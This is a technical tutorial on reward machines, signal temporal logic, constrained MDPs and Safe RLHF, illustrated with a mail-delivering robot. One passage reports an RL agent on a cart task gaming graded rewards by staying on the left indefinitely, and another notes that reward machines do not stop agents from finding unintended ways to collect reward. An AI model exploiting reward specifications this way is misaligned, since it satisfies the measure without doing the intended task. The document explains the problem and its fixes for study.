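Suppose the mail robot must fetch the mail, then bring it to the lab, and never enter the stairwell on the way. It picks up the mail by entering the mailroom. A simple machine for this task has two ordinary states and two terminal ones, "delivered" and "failed". After each move it reads the label of the location that the robot has just entered:

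| Machine state | reads ∅ | reads {m} | reads {l} | reads {s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mail (start) | no mail, 0 | carrying, 0 | no mail, 0 | failed, 0 |
| Carrying | carrying, 0 | carrying, 0 | delivered, 1 | failed, 0 |

The step from the corridor into the lab earns 1 if the robot has already been to the mailroom and 0 if it has not. The reward is therefore non-Markovian over the environment's states, because the state, action and next state do not determine it. Pairing each environment state with the machine state makes the reward Markovian, since the step into the lab always earns 1 from (corridor, carrying) and 0 from (corridor, no mail). These pairs form a product MDP just like the one built from an automaton, so Q-learning on them keeps its usual guarantee of converging to an optimal policy.

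A reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition. With more states, the reward can also depend on the past, as long as a finite number of regular expressions can distinguish the relevant histories. This allows loops, conditions and subtasks in any order, but not unlimited counting. For example, no reward machine can give the robot a reward of n for its nth delivery, for every n, because it would need a new state for each delivery.

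### What the learner can do with the machine

An agent that learns on the product without using the reward machine's structure updates one table entry per step. If the robot wanders into the lab without the mail, for example, it learns only that going to the lab does not start the task.

An agent that can read the machine learns more from the same step. How the robot moves does not depend on the machine state, so the algorithm can work out what would have happened in every other machine state. In "carrying", the same step would have earned 1 and ended the task. The algorithm therefore creates one experience for each machine state and updates them all:

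- (corridor, no mail) → (lab, no mail), reward 0;
- (corridor, carrying) → (lab, delivered), reward 1.

When the robot later finds the mail, it has already learned the last step of the delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). CRM needs an off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. It adds only two lines to Q-learning. Because each invented experience has the same probability as a real one, the convergence proof for Q-learning still applies. The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate value function for each machine state. The two methods are identical when values are stored in tables, but with neural networks QRM needs one network per machine state.

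A second method breaks the task into subtasks. For each pair of connected machine states, the agent learns a policy for getting from one to the other, with a bonus for arriving. A higher-level policy chooses which subtask policy to run next. This often speeds up early learning, but it can lead to a worse solution, because the agent learns each subtask policy without considering what comes afterwards. Suppose the building has two mailrooms. The first is three steps from the robot's starting point and ten from the lab, and the second is five steps from the start and four from the lab. For the "fetch the mail" subtask, the agent learns to go to the first mailroom because it is nearer, so the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

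The machine can also supply intermediate rewards automatically. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ. To find a useful Φ, the algorithm treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can freely choose the next label. With γ = 0.9, "carrying" then has the value 1 and "no mail" the value 0.9. Setting Φ to minus these values, and to 0 in terminal states, gives the robot an extra 0.09 for each step without the mail and 0.1 for each step carrying it.

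But entering the stairwell now earns 0.9 without the mail and 1 with it, because Φ has to be 0 in every terminal state, good or bad. The optimal policy stays the same because the extra rewards total 0.9 on every run from the start. Idling in the corridor forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as going straight down the stairs. The original machine also gives both the same reward, 0, so a designer who wants to distinguish them has to write a penalty into the machine.

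### The original experiments

The 2018 experiments compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and with two hierarchical methods, one of which used the machine to rule out useless subtasks. All agents learned several tasks at once. The simplest environment was an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. Over 30 independent trials, QRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. The hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the training time. QRM also outperformed the other methods on ten crafting tasks in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, and on ten tasks in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The ball tasks have continuous states and required neural networks, for which QRM has no convergence guarantee.

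The 2020 experiments added single tasks because some readers had concluded that QRM only worked when an agent learned many tasks together. In the office, over 60 trials, CRM still beat Q-learning on one task, but by a smaller margin than on four. The most demanding tests used a simulated two-legged "cheetah", and the agent chose the force at each of its six joints. In one test, the agent had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and the subtask method about six. The subtask policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot, whereas the agent trained with CRM learned to brake in time to turn round. The same learning algorithm without CRM was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

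CRM was unreliable in a second cheetah task, where the robot had to run through a row of points and got a reward only at the last one, because relabelling its experience with other machine states rarely turned up a reward it had not already found. With the subtask method, which gave a bonus at every point, the robot reached the end in under 90 steps.

Both methods need less experience but more computation. On the four office tasks, Q-learning took 2.9 seconds on average, CRM 32.1 and the subtask method 38.6. On the ten ball tasks, the averages were 3.1, 23.4 and 37.1 hours. Where experience is quick to collect, as in a fast simulator, the added computation may cancel much of the gain, although extra time did not make the plain learner succeed on the cheetah's laps. Automatic shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the grids but not in the continuous environments. All the experiments assumed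 that the agent detects every proposition correctly.

### Graded rewards and yes-or-no formulas

A run either satisfies or violates a formula, but a reward machine can give a reward of 10 for an urgent letter and 1 for a catalogue, subtract a little for each step, and subtract 50 for the stairwell. The cheetah's machine combined a reward for laps with a small penalty for using force. Machines are more expressive than formulas in this respect, but the designer again has to balance rewards against each other. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not in general stop an agent from finding unintended ways to collect reward.

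Designers who prefer to write formulas can still use the learning methods for reward machines. Camacho and colleagues proposed in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) that people write rewards in whatever formal language suits them, then translate them into reward machines as a common format. The translation is simplest for LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, and Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues note in *Do It for HER* (2026) that this automaton is a simple reward machine that gives only rewards of 0 or 1. If it gives a reward of 1 at the end of a satisfying run and there is no discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. With discounting, the agent again prefers quick successes to likely ones.

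Formulas can change their meaning on finite traces. GF m requires F m to hold at every step, including the last. No steps follow the last one, so GF m is true exactly when the robot ends in the mailroom. Likewise, GF l requires it to end in the lab. The robot cannot end in two rooms at once, so no finite trace satisfies the patrol formula GF m ∧ GF l.

On infinite traces, a reward machine without terminal states can run forever and give a reward for each completed round, but with discounting, this is the scheme that sent the robot along the short route past the stairs. The reward machine of Le and colleagues uses average rewards and avoids this problem.

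### Inferring the machine from experience

If nobody supplies the machine, the agent can try to infer it from traces of labels and rewards. The method that Xu and colleagues published in 2020 starts with a guess and learns a policy as if the guess were right. When the agent receives a reward that the guessed machine would not have given, the method stores the trace as a counterexample. It then uses a constraint solver to look for a machine that reproduces all the stored traces, trying one state, then two, and so on, so the first machine it finds is the smallest that fits. Small machines are easier to read and speed up learning.

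This works only if the rewards are free of noise. Suppose the robot delivers the mail twice by the same route and receives a reward of 0.95 the first time and 1.02 the second. A deterministic machine gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so no machine fits both traces. If the two routes differ slightly, a machine may fit both, but only by using extra states to account for the 0.07 difference. As more traces come in, the machine keeps growing to fit the noise.

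*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; shorter version 2022) lets the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. Only the expected rewards need to be right, since two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies. The algorithm assumes a known bound on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that bound of the machine's prediction. When it finds a counterexample, it first tries shifting the machine's predicted rewards, and it searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then re-estimates each expected reward from all the data.

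They prove that the algorithm converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards, and so to an optimal policy, provided that the noise does not hide differences that matter. For example, if one event's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, any reward from the second could also have come from the first. The algorithm may then merge the two events, although their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.15.

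The experiments ran each method ten times. In one environment, the agent had to find equipment, mine gold or platinum and take it to a market with fluctuating prices. The new algorithm reached an optimal policy faster than an alternative that replays each surprising run 20 times and averages the rewards. The method of Xu and colleagues timed out while building ever larger machines. In a farming task with random transitions, the averaging method also got stuck, because it could not reproduce the same run even five times. In tests without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

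### Inferring the machine from behaviour alone

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the rewards and labels too. The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and an upper bound on the number of machine states, and can find out how an expert chooses actions after any history of environment states. From this, it has to recover both the machine and the labelling function.

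If the expert acts differently in the same corridor after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories rules out some candidate combinations of machine and labelling, and a solver searches for those that remain. With |S| environment states and at most u machine states, histories longer than |S|u² cannot rule out any more candidates. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, this bound is 256 steps.

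In practice, nine steps were enough in both test tasks. For a robot patrolling four areas in order, 36 solutions remained, all of them the correct machine and labelling with the names exchanged. An observer of the mail robot could learn that two rooms play different roles and in what order the robot visits them, but not that one of them is called the mailroom. Observation also cannot distinguish two machines that lead the expert to act identically after every history. Learning the rewards requires a separate step, and different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour.

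Checking all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million informative pairs and took up almost 25 gigabytes. The active version of the method starts with shorter histories and asks about the pairs that divide the remaining candidates most evenly, so each answer can eliminate about half the candidates. It found the same 36 solutions with 292,000 pairs, in about half the time. With the larger of two sample sizes, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials reached these 36 solutions by a depth of 13 steps, whereas asking about random pairs still left 378 candidates on average. The method requires the expert's exact action probabilities, which an observer of a real robot would have to estimate, and so far it works only in small, discrete environments.

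### Real-valued signals and deadlines

The mail robot's formula sets no deadline, and its propositions have the same truth values whether the robot passes a centimetre or a metre from the stairs. Signal temporal logic (STL) addresses both limitations. Its basic statements are inequalities about real-valued signals, such as "the distance d to the lab is less than 1 metre", and its temporal operators include time intervals. The formula G F[0,300] (d < 1) requires that, from any moment, the robot comes within a metre of the lab in the next 300 seconds, so visits that grow ever further apart in time violate it.

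STL also gives every run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score measures the margin. For d < 1, the score at a given moment is 1 − d. "And" takes the minimum of two scores and "or" the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum over its interval. If the closest the robot gets to the lab in its worst five minutes is 0.8 metres, the formula above has a score of 0.2; if it is 1.5 metres, the score is −0.5.

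The score depends on the whole run, so it is non-Markovian and not a ready-made reward. Adding recent history to the agent's state solves this for short formulas but becomes unmanageable for long ones. Two papers from 2026 use reward machines instead.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep a hand-written reward machine and use short STL formulas as the events that trigger its transitions. One of their tests extends the task of balancing a pole on a cart: the cart must also go to region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart has reached A, and 10 per step in B. Because of these graded rewards, some agents learned to stay on the left and collect 2 per step indefinitely. Someone had to notice this problem before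 a formula could be written to fix it. The researchers added a second machine that uses an STL formula to end the episode once the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without the second machine had stayed near 800.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) derives the machine from the STL formula. A finite set of machine states is not enough, because obligations that start at different times need separate timers. If every letter has to reach the lab within ten minutes of arriving, three letters that arrive at different times need three timers. The machine therefore keeps a list of clocks, each with a record of the automaton's state for that obligation. The agent's reward is proportional to how much of this list is in accepting states. To encourage a safety margin,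 the machine treats an inequality that only just holds as true only with some probability.

They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. This condition is hard to meet because the agent earns nothing in non-accepting states while discounting continues, so any task that begins with a journey to a goal has a return below 1 even if the agent acts optimally. Their own test task begins this way, so the result does not apply to it and the experiments are the main evidence.

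In these experiments, a cart or robot arm had to move a signal x above 3 and later below −3, return it to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit, and never let it leave the range from −6 to 6. Across five simulated environments, the agents learned to do this always or nearly always. Agents that were rewarded with the robustness score and given a record of past observations did much worse on this task, although some of them had done better without the 30-step deadline. Treating inequalities as either true or false made little difference to how often the agents succeeded, but they usually met the inequalities by smaller margins. The list of clocks had room for 50 entries. When the list is full, which can happen in a task with many simultaneous deadlines, the machine drops any new obligation and the agent permanently loses the reward for it.

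### Richer propositions and unlimited counting

In ordinary LTLf, a programmer has to write separate code to decide when a proposition such as "the robot is at the right parcel" is true. Olivieri and colleagues extend LTLf so that the formula can include the conditions themselves, for example that the robot is within a distance r of the parcel, that the parcel's code is H123 and that it weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver then checks these conditions against the current state. The researchers restrict the logic to a part that still translates into finite automata, so the methods for reward machines continue to apply. On continuous control tasks with complex goals, they got better results by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

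Other tasks have no finite automaton. If a robot may collect any number of parcels and must then deliver exactly as many, a machine would need a state for every possible number. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, instead train one neural network to predict from the history so far whether the run will satisfy the specification, and pass its internal features to a second network that chooses the actions. In their experiments, this outperformed automaton-based methods on LTL tasks and also worked on a counting task of this kind. Their proof that the features can replace the automaton state assumes that, in any given environment state, different automaton states have success probabilities that differ by at least a fixed amount. Only finitely many such probabilities fit between 0 and 1, so the proof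 covers counting only up to some limit.

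## What does a constrained Markov decision process promise?

A reward machine can give the mail robot 10 for an urgent letter and subtract 50 for the stairwell, but the designer has to choose these numbers. If 50 is too low, the robot takes too many risks, and the designer may notice only after training it. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer instead sets a limit on the unwanted outcome, and the learning algorithm works out the trade-off.

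### Rewards, costs and a limit

A CMDP adds a cost function c and a limit b to an ordinary MDP. Like the reward, the cost is a number for each state and action. For a policy π, let V_r(π) be the expected total reward and V_c(π) the expected total cost, either over a fixed number of steps or with discounting. The problem is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

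Suppose the mail robot can cut through a meeting room on each delivery. The shortcut has a reward of 1, but it disturbs a meeting, so it also has a cost of 1. The corridor has a reward and a cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3 per delivery. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy takes the shortcut 30 per cent of the time. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but here the only deterministic policies are to always take the shortcut, which exceeds the limit, and to never take it, which earns no reward.

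Learning algorithms usually handle the limit through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − b)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

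In the example, let λ start at 0 and η be 0.1. The shortcut is worth 1 − λ, so the robot takes it every time, and λ rises by 0.07 per round. After 15 rounds λ reaches 1.05. The robot then stays in the corridor and λ falls by 0.03 per round, until λ drops below 1 and the robot returns to the shortcut. From then on the pattern repeats every ten rounds, with the robot always taking the shortcut in three rounds and never taking it in the other seven. On average it takes the shortcut exactly 30 per cent of the time, but no single round produces the right policy.

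### The scalarisation fallacy

Solving an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty may not find the best policy, even when the penalty is the right one. In the example, any penalty below 1 leads to "always" and any penalty above 1 leads to "never". At exactly 1, the shortcut and the corridor are worth the same, so every policy is optimal for the combined reward. The best policy therefore has the same combined reward as the two bad ones, and solving the MDP could return any of them.

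Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that adding the constraint to the reward with a fixed weight is not enough to solve CMDPs in general. An MDP with such a combined reward always has a deterministic solution, but some CMDPs have none. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call the assumption that a fixed weight is enough the scalarisation fallacy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, go further and prove that some tasks with several objectives cannot be expressed by any single reward on states and actions.

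Another of Szepesvári's examples shows that the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. The agent starts on the left or on the right. On the left, it can stay, with zero reward and zero cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Starting on the right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the expected cost must not exceed 0. An agent that starts on the left half the time can always move right from there, but one that starts there three quarters of the time can do so on only a third of those starts. This dependence does not arise in an unconstrained MDP, where a single policy is optimal from every starting state.

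Randomised policies can be hard to defend. Szepesvári notes that a company may not want to choose at random what each customer sees, and an engineer may not want a self-driving car to act at random. But allowing only deterministic policies can lose much of the reward, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. If randomisation is allowed and the transition probabilities are known, the CMDP becomes a linear program. Its variables are the expected shares of time spent in each state taking each action, and both reward and cost are linear in them.

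In some continuous environments, however, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised ones can. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) considers one such case, in which no single state ever has positive probability, as happens when a little continuous noise affects every movement. The noise in the state can then replace the randomness in the policy.

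### Zero duality gap

For each Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, let d(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. This value is never below the best reward achievable within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit has V_c(π) − b ≤ 0, so the multiplier term never lowers L(π, λ) below that policy's reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes d(λ). Any difference between this minimum and the best reward achievable within the limit is the duality gap.

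In the shortcut example, d(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.3λ. It falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.3 at λ = 1 and then rises. Its minimum, 0.3, equals the best achievable reward, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the proof works with shares of time instead. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares of time are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are the same weighted average. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

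The theorem covers all randomised policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every policy the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. The dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ*‖₁B) · ε/(1 − γ).

Here B₀ bounds the main reward, B bounds the constrained rewards, and ‖λ*‖₁ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the last factor multiplies the approximation error by 100. The paper also concedes that most policy networks do not meet the assumption. They typically output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they cannot represent a choice between two very different actions.

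In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge, which was on the shorter path, with 99 per cent probability. The agent learned to take the longer path. The duality gap vanished when the researchers computed the best policy exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. It widened when they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy at all.

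### Why the right price need not give the right policy

A zero gap means that the dual problem gives the correct optimal *value*. The same four researchers later showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that we can learn little about the policy from that value. Their example is a monitoring task that fits the mail robot's building. From the corridor, the robot must go to the mailroom or the lab, and from either room it can stay or return to the corridor. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor. The robot can solve this by tossing a coin at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

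The combined reward is 1 per step in the corridor plus a bonus per step in each room. If both bonuses are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the corridor and too little in at least one of the rooms. If either bonus is above 1, the robot moves into the room with the larger one and stays there. The optimal bonuses are both exactly 1, but then all three places give the same reward and every policy maximises the combined reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of a CMDP are among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. In this task, however, those include every policy, so finding a solution among them is as hard as the original problem.

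They fix this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn what to do in each state for each possible setting of the multipliers. After training, the program keeps updating the multipliers while the agent works. If a robot has neglected the lab, the lab bonus rises until going there becomes worthwhile. The multiplier therefore records how far the robot has fallen behind, much as an automaton state records which room it still has to visit.

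With this method, the long-run averages on a single run satisfy every constraint with probability 1. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B now bounds how far any one step can be from its required average. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin and that each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. In the shortcut example, the robot would settle into taking three shortcuts in every ten deliveries without choosing at random. If λ started at 0, it would still begin with 15 shortcuts in a row, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the long run.

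In another test, a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. A standard method that keeps adjusting the policy can also meet such requirements on average, but it reacts more slowly. In the three-place task, it took about 8,000 more rounds to change the robot's behaviour after a multiplier crossed 1, and the robot fell further behind during the delay.

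Other researchers try to make the policy itself converge. In a simulation much like the shortcut example, Szepesvári found that the policy converged if the Lagrange multiplier changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He observed that nearly all the CMDP learning papers that used two speeds had the policy change faster.

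Ding and colleagues update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed. One of their methods adds a small reward for randomness, so the robot no longer jumps from always taking the shortcut to never taking it when the multiplier crosses 1. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward in the shortcut example, a multiplier of about 1.08 produces a probability of exactly 30 per cent. Their other method extrapolates from recent gradients, which damps the swings. They prove that the latest policy converges to an optimal one under both methods, and that a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation.

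### How many episodes does it take?

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives bounds for an agent that learns by acting in an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1. The agent should return a policy whose expected reward per episode is within ε of the best achievable.

If the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε, the agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better even without a constraint, so a constraint that allows small violations barely increases the number of episodes needed.

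If the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all, the number is on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). The Slater constant ζ is the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost of any policy. In the shortcut example it is 0.3, because the policy "never" has zero expected cost. To be sure of meeting the limit b, the algorithm aims for a stricter limit, b − Δ. This can reduce the reward by up to ΔH/ζ, so Δ must be about ζε/H to keep the loss within ε. The agent then has to estimate costs to within about Δ instead of ε, and replacing ε with Δ in the bound for the easier case gives the bound above.

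The first formula gives 384,000 for the mail robot, with 12 product states, four actions, episodes of 20 steps and ε = 1. The second gives 38.4 million if ζ = 2 and 3.84 billion if ζ = 0.2. Both formulas omit constants, so only the ratios between these numbers mean much.

These are PAC guarantees, which are not possible for LTL objectives in general. But "zero violation" means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so a single run can still exceed it. The algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it used during learning, some of which may exceed the limit even in expectation. In the shortcut example, a mixture of 30 per cent "always" and 70 per cent "never" counts as zero violation. For the learning phase, Liu and colleagues bound only the total excess over all episodes, so episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

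The bounds above grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a camera image or a continuous position. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) replaces states and actions with d known features and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in them. The algorithm needs on the order of d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples if small violations are allowed and d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) if they are not. It also needs a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action, which removes the problem of exploration. A robot learning in a real building can only sample transitions from the top of the stairs by going there.

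### What a limit on expected cost leaves out

Suppose that scuffing a wall costs 1, falling down the stairs costs 1,000, and the expected cost per day must not exceed 1. One robot scuffs a wall every day. Another never scuffs anything but falls down the stairs on one day in a thousand. Both have an expected cost of 1 per day, so both satisfy the constraint.

The limit on expected cost also bounds the probability of a very costly day. If costs are never negative and the limit is b, the probability of a day costing k or more is at most b/k, by Markov's inequality. With a limit of 1, the probability of a day costing 1,000 or more is at most 0.1 per cent. Whether this is acceptable depends on the disaster, and the designer has to work that out when choosing the costs.

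One reply is to constrain the probability of the bad event itself, which an ordinary CMDP can do. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 the first time it enters the stairwell and nothing afterwards, its expected total cost over an episode equals the probability of entering. A limit of 0.01 then requires G ¬s to hold for the whole episode with probability at least 0.99. The "violated" state of an automaton records whether the robot has already entered. Some deep learning methods use whole LTL formulas as constraints in a similar way. The total cost would no longer equal the probability if costs were discounted. With γ = 0.95, first entering the stairwell at step 100 would add only about 0.006 to the total.

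A probability constraint still permits one run in a hundred to fail. A worst-case constraint requires the cost to stay within the limit on every possible run. It rules out any route with any chance of slipping, so if every route has some chance, no policy satisfies the constraint. Shields, which block unsafe actions, are often designed to provide this kind of guarantee.

Risk measures lie in between. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to low rewards. For the robot that scuffs a wall every day, the CVaR of the cost at the one per cent level is 1. For the robot that falls, a tenth of the worst one per cent of days cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 100. The first robot would meet a limit of 10 and the second would not. But an agent has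 to see rare events to estimate the CVaR. There is a 37 per cent chance that the second robot does not fall at all in a thousand days, in which case its estimated CVaR would be 0.

### Constraints in deep reinforcement learning

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy's cost within the limit, or close to it, throughout training. Each update estimates how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and does not alter the policy too much. If the policy has exceeded the limit, the update reduces the cost first.

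Related methods vary this step. One improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the permitted region. Another ignores the cost until it exceeds the limit, and then works only on reducing it. A third adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. According to Ding and colleagues, several of these methods perform impressively in experiments, but most of the theory bounds how bad a single update can be and does not show that the policies converge to an optimal one.

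Lagrangian methods are simpler, because they need only a standard learning algorithm and one extra number per constraint. But they can be slow to correct violations. In the shortcut example, the robot exceeded the limit 15 times before the penalty was high enough. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated this delay as a control engineering problem. The usual update responds only to the accumulated violation, so they added terms for the current violation and for how fast it is changing, which reduces the overshoot.

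### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. The model can refuse too often if harmlessness is given more weight, or comply with dangerous requests if helpfulness is.

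In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which treats this as a CMDP. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, one model r(x, y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, and a separate cost model c(x, y) scores how harmful it is. Fine-tuning then maximises the expected reward subject to

E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where d is the limit. It uses a Lagrangian with an adjustable multiplier, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

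The expectation here is an average over prompts as well as responses. If 90 per cent of the prompts are innocuous and have a cost of 0, a limit of 0.05 allows an average cost of 0.5 on the other 10 per cent. Adding more innocuous prompts to the training data would loosen the constraint on the dangerous ones, just as the agent in Szepesvári's example could use credits from one starting state in the other.

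In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object to constraining the expected cost because it can hide rare but severe harms, such as leaks of private data. They would prefer the fine-tuned model's costs to be lower than a reference model's across the whole distribution. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, and add up the gaps wherever the fine-tuned model's cost is lower. The training constraint requires this sum to reach a set minimum.

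On the BeaverTails test prompts, their model was more harmless than one trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests unlike those in training. But the unweighted constraint ignores the parts of the cost distribution where the fine-tuned model is worse. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 1, while the fine-tuned model's responses have a cost of 0 in 99 per cent of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The gaps in its favour add up to 0.99, almost the largest possible sum if costs cannot be negative, although the average cost has risen from 1 to 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself establish that one distribution is better throughout. They also offer a weighted version, which would reject this model if all the weight were on the worst one per cent.

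Other successors keep the limit on expected cost but change how they enforce it. HC-RLHF (2025) accounts for errors in estimating expected cost from a finite sample by requiring high confidence that the fine-tuned model meets the limit. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses extrapolated updates to address the multiplier's instability, as Ding and colleagues did for CMDPs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates its response.

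*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. The scalarisation fallacy does not rule out a fixed penalty that applies only to expected cost above the limit. In the shortcut example, a penalty of 2 for each unit above 0.3 makes 30 per cent the unique best choice, because the penalised reward rises up to that point and then falls. But such a penalty depends on the policy's average behaviour, so it is no longer a reward for single actions.

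All these methods that use a cost model constrain its scores rather than harm itself. If the cost model gives a harmful response a low score, that response counts little toward the limit, and fine-tuning may teach the language model to produce more responses like it. Several groups also use the same reward and cost models. The experiments in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, use the public ones from the Safe RLHF project, both trained on one dataset of human preferences.

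## Can an agent learn a temporal logic objective from finitely many trials?

A designer can calculate before training how many episodes are enough for a constrained MDP, but no such number exists for most temporal logic objectives. Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent can learn an LTL objective with a PAC guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. "Stay in the lab for the first two steps" is finitary, but "never enter the stairwell", "eventually reach the lab" and the mail robot's patrol formula are not.

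PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of steps it needs can grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This number must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them, so the same number of steps must be enough in every environment of a given size.

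### Two buildings that look the same

Suppose the robot stands in a corridor between a red door and a blue door, and its formula is F l, "eventually reach the lab". Both doors can jam, so each push opens a door only with probability p. If the door opens, the robot goes through and cannot come back. In building A, the red door leads to the lab and the blue door to a storeroom. In building B, the two are swapped. A robot that keeps pushing the correct door reaches the lab with probability 1 for any p > 0.

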